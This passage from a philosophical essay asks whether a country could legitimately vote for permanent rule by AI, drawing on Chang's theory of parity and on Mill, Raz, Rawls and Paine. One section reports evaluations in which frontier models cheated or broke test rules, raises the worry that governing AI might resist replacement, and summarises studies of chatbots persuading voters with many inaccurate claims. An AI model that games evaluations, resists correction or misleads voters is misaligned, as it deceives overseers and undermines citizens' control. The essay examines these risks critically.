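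It is less clear that anyone expected union to transform their core values. Many people presumably voted to join Canada because they wanted to be better off, and they would still have wanted that afterwards. The vote count cannot show whether they also committed, in Chang's sense, to becoming Canadian.

### The charter vote under each description

A country might be aspiring, in Callard's sense, if it began with small trials because its people dimly saw something good in a life run by AI. If it went straight to a vote, the same 55 per cent could come about in several ways, and a real vote would no doubt combine them.

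| Description | How supporters see the choice | What the vote amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Their given reasons leave both ways of life open, and together they stand behind one feature, such as fair administration | They adopt the charter for the sake of that feature |
| Opting | They could sensibly refuse, and they know that the charter will change their values and that they can't go back | They choose by their present values, and go on measuring their new life against self-government |
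| Converting | They know that everything is about to change, but feel that they have no alternative | They ratify what seems inevitable, and later condemn the age of politicians |
| Drifting (Ullmann-Margalit) | AI already runs most departments, and the charter looks like one more small step | They make a big change without noticing that it is big |
| Drifting (Chang) | They know that it is a big change, but the neighbouring countries are all making it | They go along with it without standing behind it |
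| Plumping | They find the two ways of life on a par and are tired of arguing | They say yes arbitrarily, and gain no new reason to defend their choice |

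## Whether self-government and rule by AI could be on a par

Even if a country can commit in Chang's sense, its commitment can make the charter the better choice only if given reasons don't already determine which option is better. Voting wholeheartedly for the charter won't change the fact that self-government is better, if it is, and if the charter is already better, no commitment is needed to make it so.

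Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, says that many choices between government policies are on a par, so reasons leave them open. But the charter is a choice about who will make the policies from now on, and it may be easier than choosing between a tax cut and a new hospital.

### Better in what respect?

The answer depends on the covering consideration, the respect in which we compare the options. One such consideration is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. If the systems are as good at administration as they seem, hospitals and schools will improve, and the charter is probably better for welfare. Some citizens would miss taking part in politics, but others would be glad to be rid of political campaigns.

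Comparing them on freedom could lead to the opposite answer. If freedom just means being left alone, an AI administration might interfere less than a parliament does. But if it means not living under a power you can't dismiss, self-government is clearly better, even if the AI shortens hospital queues, because the charter abolishes the means of dismissal.

It is harder to say which option is more just. AI courts might be better than tired judges at treating similar cases alike, and a budget set by AI might stop favouring ministers' home districts. But citizens may have a claim to an equal say in the laws they live under, and the charter would take that say away. Neither option looks clearly more just, and they don't look equally just either.

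So the options might be on a par for justice even though the charter is better for welfare and worse for freedom. Voters need a broader consideration that includes all three, such as how good a society the country would be. A campaign could avoid this difficulty by insisting on a narrower consideration. The government would practically win the referendum by persuading people that it is about welfare, as would the charter's opponents by persuading them that it is about freedom.

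### Improving the charter

Suppose a voter has taken all this into account and judges that neither way of life is better. She then learns that a building permit would take five weeks under the charter instead of six. If she had thought the options equally good, this should make her prefer the charter. It almost certainly wouldn't, so she doesn't think they are equal. But this small-improvement test doesn't check her judgement that neither is better, because a convinced democrat, who thinks self-government far better, would be just as unmoved by faster permits.

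We can learn more from a bigger change, such as letting citizens repeal the charter in a vote every ten years. Many opponents would care about this far more than about any number of permits, which suggests that they object mainly to the charter's permanence and less to AI. Supporters would lose little, since the same systems would run the same hospitals. Permanence has some advantages, such as letting the systems plan a railway over thirty years without the risk of repeal, but these look small compared with the chance to correct a mistake.

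This matters because two options may be on a par while a third is better than one of them. A student who finds law and philosophy on a par still shouldn't commit to a law job if the same firm is offering her a better one. Likewise, even if the permanent charter and self-government were on a par, the country would have most given reason not to choose the permanent charter when it could have a better, repealable one. The referendum didn't offer a repealable charter, but whoever drafted the ballot could have added one.

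### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill (1861) rejects the common view that a good despot would be the best government if we could find one. He thinks the job would be appallingly hard, because the despot would have to supervise every branch of the administration and find the few people able to supervise others for him. AI systems might manage this easily. But Mill says his argument doesn't depend on this difficulty. Even if the despot overcame it, one superhumanly active mind would be running the affairs of "a mentally passive people".

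Mill expects people who can't affect what their country does to stop thinking about it, because they have little reason to. In the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he asks whether humanity is better off with the type of character that struggles against evils or the type that endures them, and he thinks popular government is much better for character.

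Mill seems to exaggerate when he says that absolute power implies a passive people. Citizens under the charter could still start businesses, raise children and run choirs, and some might do so more energetically without politics to distract them. But they would lose the practice that comes from sitting on a council or persuading a neighbour. Chang similarly worries that AI's efficiency could tempt us to hand over more and more decisions until we forget how to make good ones, much as we stopped remembering phone numbers. Few people miss knowing phone numbers, but forgetting how to govern would matter most if the systems failed and somebody had to take over.

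Mill also argues that a despot who allows a free press faces a dilemma when most people turn against one of his policies. If he gives way, he is really a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he doesn't, he must either silence his critics or live with a permanent quarrel. The charter's systems would face the same choice whenever the polls went against them. They could make this dilemma less severe by following public opinion about where to put a park but ignoring it about whether a defendant is guilty. Democracies already do something like this with their courts. But under the charter, the systems would also decide which questions public opinion should settle.

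### Ruling oneself and being ruled

A more direct argument for self-government is that it makes each citizen her own ruler. This is hard to believe in an electorate of eight million, where one vote almost never changes the result and the losers must obey laws they opposed. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) bases the case for democracy on social equality, and denies that it rests on autonomy, self-government or giving people what they want. As Sharp (2023) explains in a review of Kolodny's later book, people have a claim not to be subordinate to others, distinct from their claims to better lives or to respect for their rights.

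The argument works well against a human despot, however kind, because he stands above everyone else. It is less clear that it works against AI, because if no person controls the systems, no citizen stands above any other. A supporter could even say that citizens would be more equal under the charter than under parliamentary government, where ministers have more power than their neighbours.

One reply is that somebody would control the systems. The people who build and repair them would be well placed to do so, as the investigation of the agency behind Albania's Diella suggests. Another reply is that the systems themselves might be the superiors. Supporters could answer that people are no more subordinate to a machine than to the weather. But supporters also praise the systems for their good judgement, which makes the systems unlike the weather.

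If either reply is right, equality gives people a strong reason to vote no. That reason need not be decisive, since they might reasonably accept some inequality in return for much better hospitals, but it would make parity harder to reach.

### The case for whoever governs best

The opposing view is that authority should go to whoever uses it best. Raz, who defends incomparability, also developed a well-known version of this view, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this conception, an authority normally has a claim to your obedience if you would follow the reasons that apply to you better by obeying it than by judging for yourself. For example, you should contribute your fair share to public services, so if an AI system can work out that share better than you can, you have reason to pay the amount it calculates.

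Raz adds that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. You might let an expert choose your medicine but not your husband. Public decisions include both kinds. Deciding how thick a bridge should be is like choosing a medicine, while deciding whether to spend more on the old or the young seems more like choosing a husband, at least once the facts are known.

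The service conception also gives the charter less support than it seems to. Under this conception, authority is specific to each matter, so a system that manages drains very well may have no authority over wars. That authority also lasts only as long as the system does the job better than the people it governs. It doesn't follow that a country should give up the power to dismiss the system.

Defenders of democracy still can't ignore results. The philosopher David Estlund, who calls superior rule by the wise "epistocracy", warns against assuming that democrats can easily dismiss its challenge by justifying democracy on wholly non-instrumental grounds. Many who justify democracy that way accept that results matter too, so they need to explain why a large enough improvement in results wouldn't outweigh the loss of an equal say.

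Lawyers have a narrower version of this dispute. Some say machines should make legal decisions because they make better ones, and others say humans should because they can explain their decisions. Cox (2026) offers a new reason to doubt each argument, and parity is a further reason to doubt the first. If two budgets are on a par, neither is better, so a machine's skill at finding the better decision can't justify letting it choose between them.

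### Permanent misrule

One reason given for self-government is that voters can usually remove a bad government, even if elections often produce one. To see how much this matters, suppose, as an invented example, that the AI systems under the charter have a 1 per cent chance each year of going badly wrong and never recovering, while elections take place every four years and each has a one in four chance of producing an equally bad government. The middle column is for a charter with a vote every ten years, in which citizens replace any systems that have gone wrong.

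| | Permanent charter | Charter with a vote every ten years | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any misrule in 60 years | 45% | 45% | 99% |
| Average years of misrule in 60 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Average years of misrule in 120 | 51 | 6 | 30 |

Over sixty years, the permanent charter and self-government do equally badly on average, but the permanent charter has a 55 per cent chance of no misrule and otherwise leads to misrule that never ends. Someone might think the two were on a par. Over 120 years, however, the permanent charter is clearly worse than self-government, and the charter with a vote is much better than either. The table assumes that citizens notice when the systems have gone wrong and that the systems then let themselves be replaced.

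Tests of current AI give some reason to worry about both assumptions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, found cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches its goal by means that nobody intended or authorised. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text in a simulated computer system while following clear rules. All five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

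Other systems may behave better or worse. If they differ much, a country's choice of system would matter a great deal, and under a permanent charter the country could choose only once.

An administration that cheated might cut hospital waiting times by striking patients off the list. Cheating also weakens the evidence for the charter. As AISI points out, a model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. The voters believe that the systems govern well because the systems have done well in trials, and some of those results may come from exploiting such flaws.

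Public trust in a system is separate from the system's reliability, but it still matters because an administration that people distrust will find it harder to collect taxes or run a vaccination campaign. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests one source of distrust. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him. Citizens may feel the same about a system that never finds a decision hard. That feeling could fade with familiarity, whether or not the system deserved more trust.

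None of these reasons shows that self-government is better than every form of rule by AI. If citizens could repeal the charter and nobody secretly controlled the systems, a reasonable person might well find the two on a par. It is much harder to believe that rule under the permanent charter is on a par with self-government.

### Whether there would still be a people

Chang says that a transformative choice can make you a very different sort of person, but you must still be a person afterwards, and still be you. She sets aside choices about whether to turn into a tree or a cockroach. This limit matters more for a country than for a person. Every citizen would still be a person under the charter, but the country is supposed to make the commitment, so it must also survive as an agent.

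Someone who lets her husband decide everything for twenty years can still change her mind, because she keeps the ability to decide for herself. A people ruled by AI may lose that ability. On theories of group agency such as List and Pettit's, a group has a mind of its own only because its members are organised to form judgements and act on them together. If elections, referendums and parliament all disappear, the people may have no way to decide to bring them back. This seems closer to ceasing to be an agent than to taking a long break from making decisions.

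The state would still collect taxes and sign treaties, perhaps more consistently than before, and by some standards it would be a better agent than it used to be. But AI systems would be making its decisions, and it is not obvious that this agent would be the people who voted. Newfoundlanders chose their future after fourteen years of appointed government, but only once Britain had arranged a vote, and under the charter nobody could arrange one.

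If the people did not survive as an agent, committing would help the charter only briefly, because a will-based reason lasts only as long as someone keeps willing it. On polling day, the country might have most reason to adopt the charter because it had committed to fair administration, but soon afterwards no collective will would remain to sustain that commitment. Individual citizens could keep their own commitments, but those would give reasons only to them. The country would be left with its given reasons, which never favoured the charter over self-government.

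### Systems that stop and ask

Chang's proposals for AI would leave hard choices to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she welcomes help from machines with decisions about taxes, health spending and even war, and doubts that any government could restrict them to being only aids. She objects that current designs leave no room for hard choices. She wants a machine to recognise when options are on a par and, in a line that Wang quotes, to "halt its processing and await human input".

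A research project that Chang leads at Oxford is trying this out on simplified models. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, one part of the project deals with recruitment. When two candidates present a hard choice, the system refers it to the hiring committee, and the committee's answer affects the system's later decisions. Chang thinks the approach could also matter in politics and governance, which are full of hard choices.

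Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts Chang's diagnosis. He asks which human values she has in mind, and objects that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That is true, but a system can weigh many factors and still give each option a single score. Wang, who criticises Chang on other grounds, agrees with her that such a system can't represent a choice as hard.

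As a remedy, Wang suggests giving a system several reasonable sets of weights instead of one. Suppose it has to choose between a maternity ward and a railway. If every set favours the ward, it builds the ward. If some sets favour the ward and others the railway, and a slightly better railway wouldn't make them all favour the railway, the choice is hard.

Wang's main criticism is that Chang hasn't shown why machines need to recognise hard choices. Ordinary software has made decisions for us for decades without doing so, and a self-driving car that stopped at every hard choice would be dangerous. Chang also doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and a chatbot can already tell you that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang also thinks that machines don't respond to reasons and that applying a theory about reasons to them is therefore unhelpful. The point about cars is a good one, but a decision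 about a national budget can wait a few weeks. Wang accepts that the problem grows as AI becomes more general and people supervise it less, and the charter would take both changes about as far as they can go.

Suppose an administration did stop and ask its citizens about hard decisions. If it made 100,000 decisions a year and found 2 per cent of them hard, it would ask 2,000 questions a year, or more than five a day. Nobody could vote on all of those, so citizens would probably elect people to answer for them, which would bring back a parliament. Its members would decide questions like the ward and the railway, but none of the easy ones that make politicians popular. The return of a parliament would dismay supporters who voted for the charter to escape political argument.

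The country could answer fewer questions by answering more general ones. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs deteriorate on the way. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, identified those that did worse than another rule on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once somebody has chosen a rule, a computer can rank the patients for every liver. Citizens could vote on such rules and leave the individual cases to AI. That would be sensible, but it would still be a form of self-government, much as it is when a legislature passes a law and officials apply it.

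If the systems didn't ask, they could decide hard cases at random, which Chang calls plumping. Wang points out that this takes little time or effort and is perhaps fair, and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang holds that how the options compare never makes a coin toss permissible in a hard choice. Wang seems right about holidays, and perhaps about which of two similar villages gets the new library, but few people would want to live under a government that decided whether to go to war by tossing a coin.

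The systems might instead settle hard choices by making their own commitments. Wang says that no known technology lets an AI system revise its aims as freely as people revise theirs, and that a system that could do so might come to pursue aims we don't share. Even if this approach worked, the system's commitments wouldn't give the citizens a reason. For Chang, a will-based reason applies only to whoever wills it, so the system might have most reason to build the railway while the people who had to ride on it did not.

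In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang compares AI systems that make people's choices for them to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. People may also find it harder to leave a society run by AI than grown children do to leave their parents' home.

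An AI system might instead predict what the citizens would commit to and act on that. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's answer that even if a machine predicts a commitment correctly, it will be acting on values people don't have unless they actually make the commitment. Suppose the machine predicts that the country would put rural mothers before commuters, and for twenty years it builds maternity wards instead of railways. The citizens may like the wards, but they never committed to putting mothers first. By their own values, the next ward and the next railway are still on a par, yet the machine no longer treats the choice between them as hard.

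## Whether a majority may remake what its society values

Even if a country finds the charter and self-government on a par and can commit to one of them, its decision could still be illegitimate. Here, a decision is legitimate if the people it binds have no just complaint against being bound. The student who commits to philosophy, and so makes law the wrong career for her, binds only herself, but if 55 per cent of voters commit to the charter, the other 45 per cent and their children have to live under it too.

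### Approval that the decision produces

Suppose that 90 per cent of citizens would approve of government by AI ten years after a yes vote, and that 90 per cent would approve of self-government ten years after a no vote. Supporters can't use the first figure to justify a yes vote, because opponents could use the second to justify a no vote. If only 70 per cent would approve after a no vote, government by AI would look better, but its higher approval might come from good hospitals or from its control over what schools teach.

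The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for such cases, which he called the critical theory principle. If people accept a justification for coercive power only because that same power made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count. This seems right about a dictator who has raised a generation on his own speeches. But democracies also teach children to value elections, and most adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended parents' power over children partly by arguing that the children will come to welcome what their parents did. So people's approval of a policy may count for something even if the policy helped produce it, depending on how it did so.

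In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preference changes that come from learning something from fundamental changes, which involve no new information about what the person already wanted. If a citizen comes to approve of the charter because she sees that AI courts treat tenants fairly, she has found a given reason, which people who never lived under the charter could also accept. If she approves only because she has lost her taste for political argument, she has no comparable reason to offer them.

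Fundamental changes are a weaker basis for policy because other people have to live with the result. Elster argues in *The Market and the Forum* that we can usually take a shopper's preferences as given, since her purchases mainly affect her. A citizen's preferences also affect her neighbours, who may fairly object if she holds them only out of conformity or because she has adapted to what is available. Elster adds that people sometimes want things because they can't have them. If citizens under the charter longed for elections, their longing might be as poor a guide to policy as their contentment.

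Even if the charter created the values that lead people to approve of it, their later approval can still give the government authority from then on, provided that they were able to refuse. If citizens got a real chance to end the charter after ten years and 90 per cent voted to keep it, those voters could hardly complain about the next ten years. But their vote wouldn't show that the original one was legitimate. A woman whose parents pushed her into a marriage may come to love her husband and still have a complaint against her parents. Later approval can't give the permanent charter this authority, because citizens never get the chance to refuse it.

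### The people who voted no

On Chang's theory, a will-based reason applies only to the person who wills it, so the supporters' commitment can't bind the 45 per cent. If the supporters claim that it does, they are bootstrapping. They are claiming that an option everyone was free to refuse became compulsory for everyone because they willed it.

The obvious alternative is that the losers are bound because the vote was fair. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, summarises such an argument from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Citizens disagree about matters that concern them all, and giving everyone an equal vote respects each person's view. That is a good reason to accept defeat in an ordinary election, especially since the losers can try again in four years. But the charter relies on the authority of equal votes to abolish them, so from the next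 day the losers no longer have the equal say that was supposed to reconcile them to losing.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls set a stricter standard than a fair vote. He held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, are willing to cooperate on fair terms and accept that sensible people will always disagree about religion and the good life. A constitution therefore can't rest on the claim that a quiet life without politics is best, since many reasonable people want to take part in politics.

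The charter's supporters could offer reasons of a more acceptable kind, such as that AI courts treat similar cases alike. This might help because, as Jonathan Quong argues in his defence of Rawls's approach, *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), reasonable people who disagree about justice still share premises such as fairness and equality, and differ over how to apply or weigh them. They may share no premises when they disagree about the good life. A majority can therefore impose a tax that many people think unjust, as long as it defends the tax in terms they recognise.

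The charter still fails Rawls's test, because he counted the right to vote among the constitutional essentials. He thought that repealing the First Amendment, which protects free speech and religion, would be a constitutional breakdown and not a valid amendment, even if Americans correctly followed the amendment procedure. He would surely have said the same about abolishing elections.

Supporters can reasonably reply that self-government is coercive too, and that 55 per cent of voters have just rejected it. If power must be justifiable to everyone, they may ask why politicians should go on ruling *them*. But if the charter fails, its supporters can still campaign for it, and in the meantime they can persuade parliament to put AI in charge of the drains and building permits by ordinary law. Opponents have no comparable way to get anything back if the charter passes.

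Joseph Raz offers the supporters a different defence. He is a perfectionist, meaning he thinks governments may promote good ways of life. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he points out that some of these need a whole society's support. Just as a couple can't create the institution of marriage by themselves, a citizen who wants to live under AI administration can't arrange it alone. So even a state that refuses to take sides decides which lives people can lead.

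This is true, and it is the best answer to anyone who thinks the present system is neutral. But Raz also believes that there are many good ways of life and that people need a range of them to be autonomous. If self-government and rule by AI are on a par, both deserve some support. Raz's examples of promoting the good are mostly gentle, such as honours for artists, grants for community centres and higher taxes on hunting. A permanent ban on national elections would be much harsher and would take away a good option.

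The American political theorist Michael Walzer would base the case on the people's authority to decide, not on whether the life they choose is good. He argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society is just if it is faithful to its members' shared understandings, and he defends a people's right to shape its common life, even unwisely. On this view, a philosopher who overruled the referendum would take away the right that self-government protects.

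Walzer's own account limits how far this helps. He says that when people disagree about the meaning of social goods, a just society must be faithful to their disagreement and provide channels for expressing it. A vote of 55 to 45 shows such a disagreement, and the charter closes the main channel for expressing it. Walzer also discusses Plato's comparison of government to steering a ship, and says that we trust ourselves to a navigator only after deciding where we want to go. The charter would let the AI make that decision for society.

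But if disagreement could always block a permanent change, few countries would have abolished their monarchies. In June 1946, Italians voted to replace theirs with a republic by 54.3 per cent to 45.7, almost exactly the charter's margin. The constitution that followed forbids amending the republican form of state. Most people don't regard this as an outrage against the 45.7 per cent, so a narrow majority can apparently make a permanent change without wronging the losers.

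But monarchists kept their votes, soon had members in parliament, and could influence every law except the one that settled the crown. The ban on amendment protects an arrangement in which no office belongs to anyone for life, while the charter's ban would protect one in which nobody could vote on anything. The charter seems worse because of this difference, and not merely because the margin was small or the change permanent.

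### People born later

Most of the people who would live under the charter haven't been born yet. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacked Edmund Burke for defending a declaration in which the English Parliament, a century earlier, had submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine thought every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and he called the wish to govern from beyond the grave the most ridiculous of tyrannies. Old laws stay in force, he said, because the living could repeal them and don't, which passes for consent. Nobody could consent to the permanent charter in this way, because it couldn't be repealed.

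Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then. He argued that a power of repeal would not work as well, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling people can stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes.

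Similar arithmetic applies to the charter. Suppose again that young adults replace 2 per cent of the original electorate each year, and that both camps shrink at the same rate. After five years, the people who voted yes are only 49.5 per cent of adults. After twenty-five years they are 27.5 per cent, and half of all adults have never had a vote on how they are governed.

Madison answered that one generation often does things for the benefit of the next, such as fighting a war of independence, and may fairly leave it part of the debt. He also feared the confusion that would follow each time a constitution lapsed. These are good objections to having constitutions expire every nineteen years. They support leaving the charter in place until somebody repeals it, but not banning repeal. People in sixty years may well benefit from the charter's railways, and they can still decide whether to keep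 the administration that built the railways.

The French constitution of 1793 included this principle. Article 28 of its declaration of rights ends by saying that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The legislature had to consult all the primary assemblies if a tenth of the assemblies in each of just over half the departments asked for a revision. Voters approved the constitution overwhelmingly, but the revolutionary government postponed it until the end of the war, and neither the constitution nor the right to revise it ever took effect.

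The charter differs from the many choices parents make for their children, including a language and a country, though a defender might compare them because nobody calls those choices tyranny. Parents can't avoid choosing some language, and a grown child can learn another, while voters can easily avoid making the charter permanent.

Later generations could still have a complaint against the charter even if they couldn't say that it had made them worse off. The charter would change who met and had children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would owe their existence to it. But a person born into slavery may also exist only because her parents' owner brought them together, and she has every right to object to being a slave.

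### Voting to give up the vote

John Stuart Mill considers voluntary slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) because it seems to be a hard case for anyone who thinks people may do as they like with their own lives. He says the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself. "It is not freedom," he writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this man would give up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which would defeat the purpose of leaving him alone.

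The argument also applies to a country. We respect a referendum because we respect people's right to govern themselves, and this referendum would end that right. Opponents of the charter could therefore accept that the majority should normally get its way and still deny that it can do so here.

Critics complain that Mill's argument applies to too many choices. A soldier who enlists, a nun who takes her vows and a man who spends his savings all use their freedom in ways that leave them with less of it. Robert Nozick thought that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. If freedom includes the right to make serious mistakes, it is hard to say why it should exclude the most serious one.

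Mill has a better argument in *Principles of Political Economy*. He says we should usually trust people to judge their own interests, but not when they try to decide irrevocably what will be best for them at some distant time. We trust them because they judge from experience, and that reason lapses if they decide before they have any experience and then forbid themselves to change their minds when they get some. The argument applies to the charter even if it is nothing like slavery, as long as voters have never lived under it and can't go back.

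Unlike Nozick's slave, who sells only himself, the 55 per cent would be selling the votes of the other 45 per cent as well as their own. Nobody who defends a man's right to sell his own freedom thinks that he may also sell his neighbour's.

### Whose will it was

All this assumes that the 55 per cent made up their own minds. That would be harder to establish if AI systems did much of the campaigning, and recent experiments suggest that they would be good at it.

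Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the typical set-up moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and would move those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. In a follow-up to one of the three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

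Hause Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Their American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, as Science in Poland reported. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. The shifts in those two countries averaged around ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in a group of 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which is the closest of these cases to a referendum on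 a charter.

Human campaigners also change people's minds, so AI's persuasiveness should be compared with theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

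Suppose that 52 per cent of eight million voters oppose the charter when the campaign begins. Supporters would have to convert 560,000 of them to win by 55 to 45. This would take about 1.2 million conversations at AI's success rate and between 1.6 and 2.3 million at the human rates. At 14 minutes per conversation, volunteers would need at least 380,000 hours. An AI system could hold all of its conversations in an afternoon, so its ability to hold many at once gives it a bigger advantage than its higher success rate.

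A real campaign would probably need more conversations than this. Some of the people who changed their minds in the experiment might have done so without any persuasion, and in a campaign the other side would win many voters back. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas voters can close the chat window, and people may be less willing to give up their right to vote than to change their opinion about a tax. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would carry over to a real campaign. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Voters might likewise discount what an AI says in favour of government by AI. But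 AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions.

Being persuaded doesn't by itself make a decision less the voter's own. In the 2025 experiments, AI was most persuasive when it supplied facts and evidence, and less so when it used techniques such as reframing an issue in moral terms. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the later study, AI lost its whole advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed. It seems to win by saying more, and a good campaign should give voters plenty of information.

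In the most persuasive set-ups, though, AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, are concerned about this, and they warn elsewhere that AI can exploit gaps in models' knowledge even when instructed to be truthful. The charter is an extreme case of such a gap. A model's training data covers centuries of incompetent and corrupt politicians, but it includes no record of the failures of countries run by AI, because no such country has existed.

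False claims damage the supporters' case before anyone commits to the charter. If a voter thinks the two ways of life are on a par because a chatbot invented figures about hospital deaths, she may in fact have most reason to vote no, and committing to the charter can't change that. If what she heard was true, the decision is hers, even if she heard it from a machine. There would still be a conflict of interest, since the companies that build the chatbots might also build the AI that would govern.

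A separate problem is that the effect fades. More than half of it had gone after a month, but the charter would be permanent. It seems wrong to bind people forever to an opinion that many of them would lose so soon.

### Safeguards and revocability

Several safeguards might address these complaints, and some would let the country reverse its choice, which would then no longer be a case of opting.

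| Safeguard | Who would have less to complain about | Could the country go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Several votes, years apart, before the charter starts | Voters whom a campaign won over briefly | No |
| A two-thirds majority | Opponents, who could block the charter more easily | No |
| A right to emigrate | People who can afford to leave | No, though some individuals could |
| A sunset clause, under which the charter expires unless voters renew it | Opponents and people born later | Yes, if they can still govern themselves |
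| Trials in towns that choose them | Opponents elsewhere, and voters who want evidence | Yes, if the towns can stop |

Repeated votes would reduce the effect of persuasion on the result, but perhaps not by much. In the example above, the campaign raised support from 48 to 55 per cent. If 40 per cent of that gain survived until a second vote, support would be 50.8 per cent, and the charter would still pass by a simple majority. It would fail if it needed two thirds.

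A two-thirds rule may seem unfair to supporters, because it lets a third of voters keep self-government against the wishes of everyone else. If the two ways of life are on a par, it is not obvious why the rule should favor one of them. The best answer is that a mistaken yes is worse than a mistaken no, because only a yes vote closes the question. But requiring a supermajority only reduces the number of losers. Each of them would still have the same complaint, and so would people not yet born.

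The losers could emigrate, but some would find it hard to leave. In the eighteenth century, David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language freely consents to his government by staying. He thought one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. A programmer of twenty-five might find it easy to leave, but her grandmother probably wouldn't. There would be nowhere to go if every neighbouring country had adopted a charter as well.

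A sunset clause deals with more of the complaints than the other options do. The losers could try again, each generation would get its say, and citizens could use what they had learned. It is also better than a right of repeal, for Jefferson's reason that people who want to keep the charter would have to organise a vote instead of relying on everyone else's inertia. Whether it makes the charter revocable in practice depends on what happens between votes. If nobody has run a ministry or fought an election for nineteen years, voters may renew the charter because they no longer know how to do without it. Going back would then be legal but require far too great a sacrifice, so the country would still have opted.

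Local trials could prevent this, because towns that kept their councils would still have people who knew how to run things. Of the safeguards, local trials are also the one to which Manor's work is most relevant. Manor studies polycentric orders, in which many partly independent units do the same jobs under a common set of rules, as American states do. A country can experiment by changing its whole framework, as the charter does, or by letting localities try different arrangements within it, as when a town hands its planning to AI.

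Trials within a framework would leave fewer people outvoted. Suppose the north and south of the country have equal populations, and 80 per cent of northerners but only 30 per cent of southerners want the charter. A national vote passes it by 55 to 45. If each half decides for itself, the north adopts it, the south doesn't, and only 25 per cent of the whole population is outvoted.

Manor distinguishes two benefits of such experiments. They produce data about which rules work, and they change how the people who live through them see the world. A small change, such as a different minimum wage, probably won't alter people's outlook, but a radical one, such as a community's decision to live off the grid, may well. One reason is a bias psychologists call belief in a just world, which leads people to regard the outcomes around them as deserved. Residents of an AI-run town might therefore come to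 think its decisions fair partly because they live with them.

This is the circularity problem on a smaller scale, but the country would have some protection against it. A national charter might shift everyone's outlook in the same direction. With local charters, some citizens would have the outlook common in AI-run towns and others the outlook common in self-governing towns, and they could argue with one another. Manor draws on the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who thinks that there is no neutral viewpoint from which to judge a society, and that the best substitute is to look at it from as many viewpoints as possible. People who had lived in both sorts of town would be especially worth listening to.

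Manor admits that the two benefits conflict. To get good data, the government would have to plan the trials, perhaps by choosing the towns by lot and giving them all the same system, but that would impose AI administration on people who hadn't asked for it. If towns volunteer instead, nobody outside them has much to complain about, but enthusiasts will move in, and their satisfaction will be weak evidence of how everyone else would feel.

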